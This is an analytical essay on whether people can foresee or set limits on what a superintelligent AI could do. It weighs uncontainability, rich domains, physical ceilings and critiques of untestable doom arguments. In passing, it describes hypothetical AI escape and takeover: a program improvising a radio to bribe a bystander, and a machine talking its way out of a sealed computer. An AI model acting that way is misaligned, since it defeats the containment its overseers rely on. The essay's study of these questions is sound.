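An air conditioner works because liquids boil at higher temperatures under higher pressure. One common refrigerant boils at −26 °C at normal atmospheric pressure, but at about 40 °C at ten times that pressure.

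1. Liquid refrigerant boils at low pressure in a coil inside the house, which takes heat from the room.
2. An electric compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors.
3. The hot vapour passes through a second coil outside, where it gives off heat and turns back into a liquid.
4. The liquid goes through a narrow valve, which lowers its pressure and temperature, and returns to the first coil.

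Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it knows facts that we don't and can use them to win in ways we wouldn't recognise in advance. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about air conditioners would see a loop of pipe attached to a machine that gets hot, and might reasonably guess that it was a stove.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* asks what would have happened if people in the tenth century had tried to set an upper limit on the technology of the twentieth. They would have got a great deal wrong. For example, air conditioners can make a house cooler than the coldest air, water or ice within reach, which a sensible person in the tenth century might have said was impossible. But people then could have correctly said that nobody would ever find a largest prime number, because Euclid had proved well over a thousand years earlier that there isn't one.

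The example illustrates a gap in knowledge rather than intelligence, since people in the tenth century were presumably as intelligent as we are. Supporters think this strengthens their case, because if a thousand years of learning created such a gap between equally intelligent people, a more intelligent mind should be able to go further. They also think it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. But people needed centuries of experiments to find the laws behind the air conditioner, and a new machine would have to discover unknown laws in data that people already have or do its own experiments. The example is therefore better evidence that the distant future will surprise us than that a machine will do so soon after it is switched on.

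### Rich domains

A domain is *rich* for a given mind if that mind can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use what it knows about the domain to rule outcomes out. The abstract game of tic-tac-toe is not rich for an adult. Chess meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because the rules make some outcomes impossible, such as checkmate with a lone bishop. Human psychology appears to meet both, since people are regularly surprised by new ways of manipulating each other.

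A problem can be very hard without being rich. Arbital does not count a problem as rich if anything short of the full solution is no better than a random guess. Finding the key to a good cipher is one such problem.

Yudkowsky's supporters claim that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all we know, because things in the real world affect each other in so many ways. For example, a chess player in a real room could distract or drug the opponent, swap pieces while they aren't looking, or bribe the referee. Even tic-tac-toe becomes rich against a human opponent. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the other player.

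Even an unintelligent optimiser can try arrangements that its engineers haven't thought of. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to develop a circuit that produced a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits instead worked as a radio and picked up the signal from a nearby computer.

In one version of the claim, there is at least a one-in-three chance that we can't foresee a superintelligence's options, unless it can do little more than report whether a mathematical statement has a proof. This figure is a judgement, not a measurement, but it would be high enough to worry anyone relying on a list of the machine's options.

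However, an agent may be unable to use most of the connections between things. The gravity of a 100-gram pebble on Earth accelerates the Moon by only about 5 × 10⁻²⁹ metres per second squared. No plan could depend on such a tiny effect among all the larger ones.

### Ceilings that hold

The people who defend these ideas accept that some things are impossible even for an arbitrarily intelligent agent, such as turning lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around the nucleus, which takes a few electronvolts per atom, while removing a single proton from a lead nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts. A person can rule out every chemical recipe without examining each one, because none of them changes the nucleus.

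This limit holds only for chemical methods. Physicists at CERN have turned minute amounts of lead into gold by sending lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light. A medieval sceptic who inferred from the alchemists' constant failure that nobody would ever make gold from lead would have been wrong. Ruling out only chemical methods would have been correct, but nobody at the time could have known why.

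*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses energy as its example. A superintelligence would have to get its energy from somewhere, and its heat engines would be subject to the same maximum efficiency as ours, which Sadi Carnot derived in 1824. Carnot's reasoning also limits air conditioners. If a house is at 22 °C, or 295 kelvin, and the air outside is 13 degrees hotter, each joule of electricity can remove at most

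295 / 13 ≈ 23 joules

of heat from the house. No future design can do better under these conditions. But a designer may be able to change the conditions, for example by releasing the heat into a cold stream instead of the air.

The essay adds that a superintelligence's inventions might therefore look familiar to us, but this doesn't follow from the limits alone. Carnot's formula gives the highest possible efficiency without describing the machines that could reach it, so knowing the formula would not have helped anyone in the tenth century design an air conditioner.

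### The missing aliens

Another possible limit comes from the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in a large and old universe. Suppose any sufficiently intelligent civilisation would find an undiscovered way to travel faster than light. Civilisations in much more distant galaxies could then have reached us by now, so their absence would be harder to explain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the expected number of civilisations that have reached us is 0.1 if nothing can travel faster than light and 1 if something can. If civilisations arise independently, the probability that none has reached us is e^(−0.1), or 90%, without faster-than-light travel and e^(−1), or 37%, with it. Seeing none therefore lowers the odds of faster-than-light travel by a factor of about 2.5, so odds of 1 to 100 would become about 1 to 246.

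This evidence is weak because nobody knows how common civilisations are. If they are a thousand times rarer than in the example, the factor is less than 1.001. Civilisations may also prefer not to travel, and if they had arrived long ago, humans might never have evolved to look for them. The argument also covers only abilities whose effects would be visible from a great distance. The sky would look the same to us even if an alien superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything.

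### Can anyone test these claims?

It is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that a superintelligence might always do something we can't imagine. Critics have made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that readers would expect the book to be full of evidence for its title, but that it isn't. Lawfare makes the milder criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, and perhaps can't settle, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

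One defence against the charge of untestability is that a theory can be untestable only in comparison with a rival. If two theories predict the same things up to a certain date, no earlier observation can favour either, so it is unfair to call just one of them untestable. But a theory that is compatible with every observation is untestable even without a rival. Suppose one theory says the sky is green, another says it isn't, and a third says it could be either. Looking at the sky could prove either of the first two wrong, but not the third. The claim that a superintelligence would find "some way that nobody has thought of" is uncomfortably close to the third theory.

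A claim about a result, such as "Deep Blue will win", is easy to test even for someone who can't predict the moves. But people had reasons to trust that forecast, including Deep Blue's earlier games and knowledge of how it searched, and there is no comparable record of superintelligences trying to overthrow humanity.

The critics can also object to the choice of examples. Poe's essay is memorable because he was wrong, and a list of famous mistakes can't show how often impossibility claims fail, because it leaves out the ones that turned out to be true. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and squaring the circle. The Academy was right about all four. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine since, and mathematicians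 later proved that a compass and an unmarked ruler can't solve any of the three problems. To find out how reliable such claims are, someone would have to collect them without knowing how they turned out.

The best reply to both objections is to ask what a ceiling depends on. Poe argued, in effect, that no mechanism could choose a move because none that he knew of could, so a single new mechanism refuted him. The case against perpetual motion rests on the conservation of energy. If energy is conserved in every process, it is conserved in machines that nobody has thought of yet, so a new arrangement of weights and magnets makes no difference. An inventor would have to find a process that breaks a law that has passed every test for more than 150 years.

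This also makes part of the theory testable. Someone who accepts these limits predicts that no superintelligence will build a perpetual motion machine, whatever other surprises it produces, and would be wrong if one did.

Well-tested laws can still fail outside the range where people have tested them, as Newton's law of gravity did for Mercury's orbit. Einstein's theory replaced it, but gives almost exactly the same predictions for falling apples. A limit is therefore safest when it concerns familiar conditions. Many of the limits that matter most for AI aren't based on any such law. For example, we know of no law that limits how persuasive a written message can be, so someone who says that a machine couldn't persuade anyone to let it out of a sealed computer is in much the same position as Poe.

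None of this shows that a machine *could* talk its way out. If an argument for an upper limit on a machine's abilities fails, that doesn't establish a minimum for them. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that AI may run into bottlenecks and plateaus. They deny that these will happen to be close to the human level. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who assumes such a coincidence, but a plateau well above the human level could still be too low for some of the feats that writers attribute to superintelligence.

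### The god scenario

In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), an essay for AI Impacts, Michael Wulfsohn describes the opposite problem to Poe's failure to imagine a chess machine. He could easily imagine a superintelligence that arrives suddenly, has abilities we can't imagine or counter, and gains complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put the probability of this "god scenario" well below 50%, yet it dominated his thinking and other possibilities felt much less real.

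Wulfsohn says the scenario appealed to him because he liked science fiction, valued intelligence highly and was used to worrying about unlikely but serious threats in his job. He had also first read about superintelligence in a very engaging blog post. The scenario became less compelling when his research on AI safety made him think through other futures in detail. He still thinks it is a real possibility and says he has no basis for concluding that it has led other people to make bad decisions. But his experience shows that a vivid scenario can take up far more of someone's attention than its probability justifies.

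In the comments, Wulfsohn distinguishes two possibilities. A mind with a higher quality of intelligence might understand concepts that people never could, however long they tried, just as animals can never understand mathematics. Or people might be able to understand anything given enough time, although a machine might understand it much sooner. He thinks we can't yet know which is true. One commenter doubts that humans could be near the upper limit of intelligence, because geniuses achieve so much more than average people with almost the same brains. Wulfsohn agrees that much more powerful minds are possible, but says this doesn't settle whether any concept is permanently beyond us.

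The air conditioner fits the second possibility, because a patient teacher could explain it to someone from the tenth century, though never to a chimpanzee. A less convincing example is the chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it can't conceive of ladders. In 2019, chimpanzees at Belfast Zoo propped a branch against a wall and climbed out.

If the second possibility is true, people could eventually check a superintelligence's plans for themselves. But they might not finish before the plans took effect, just as a chess player can't spend 1,100 years working out Deep Blue's next move.
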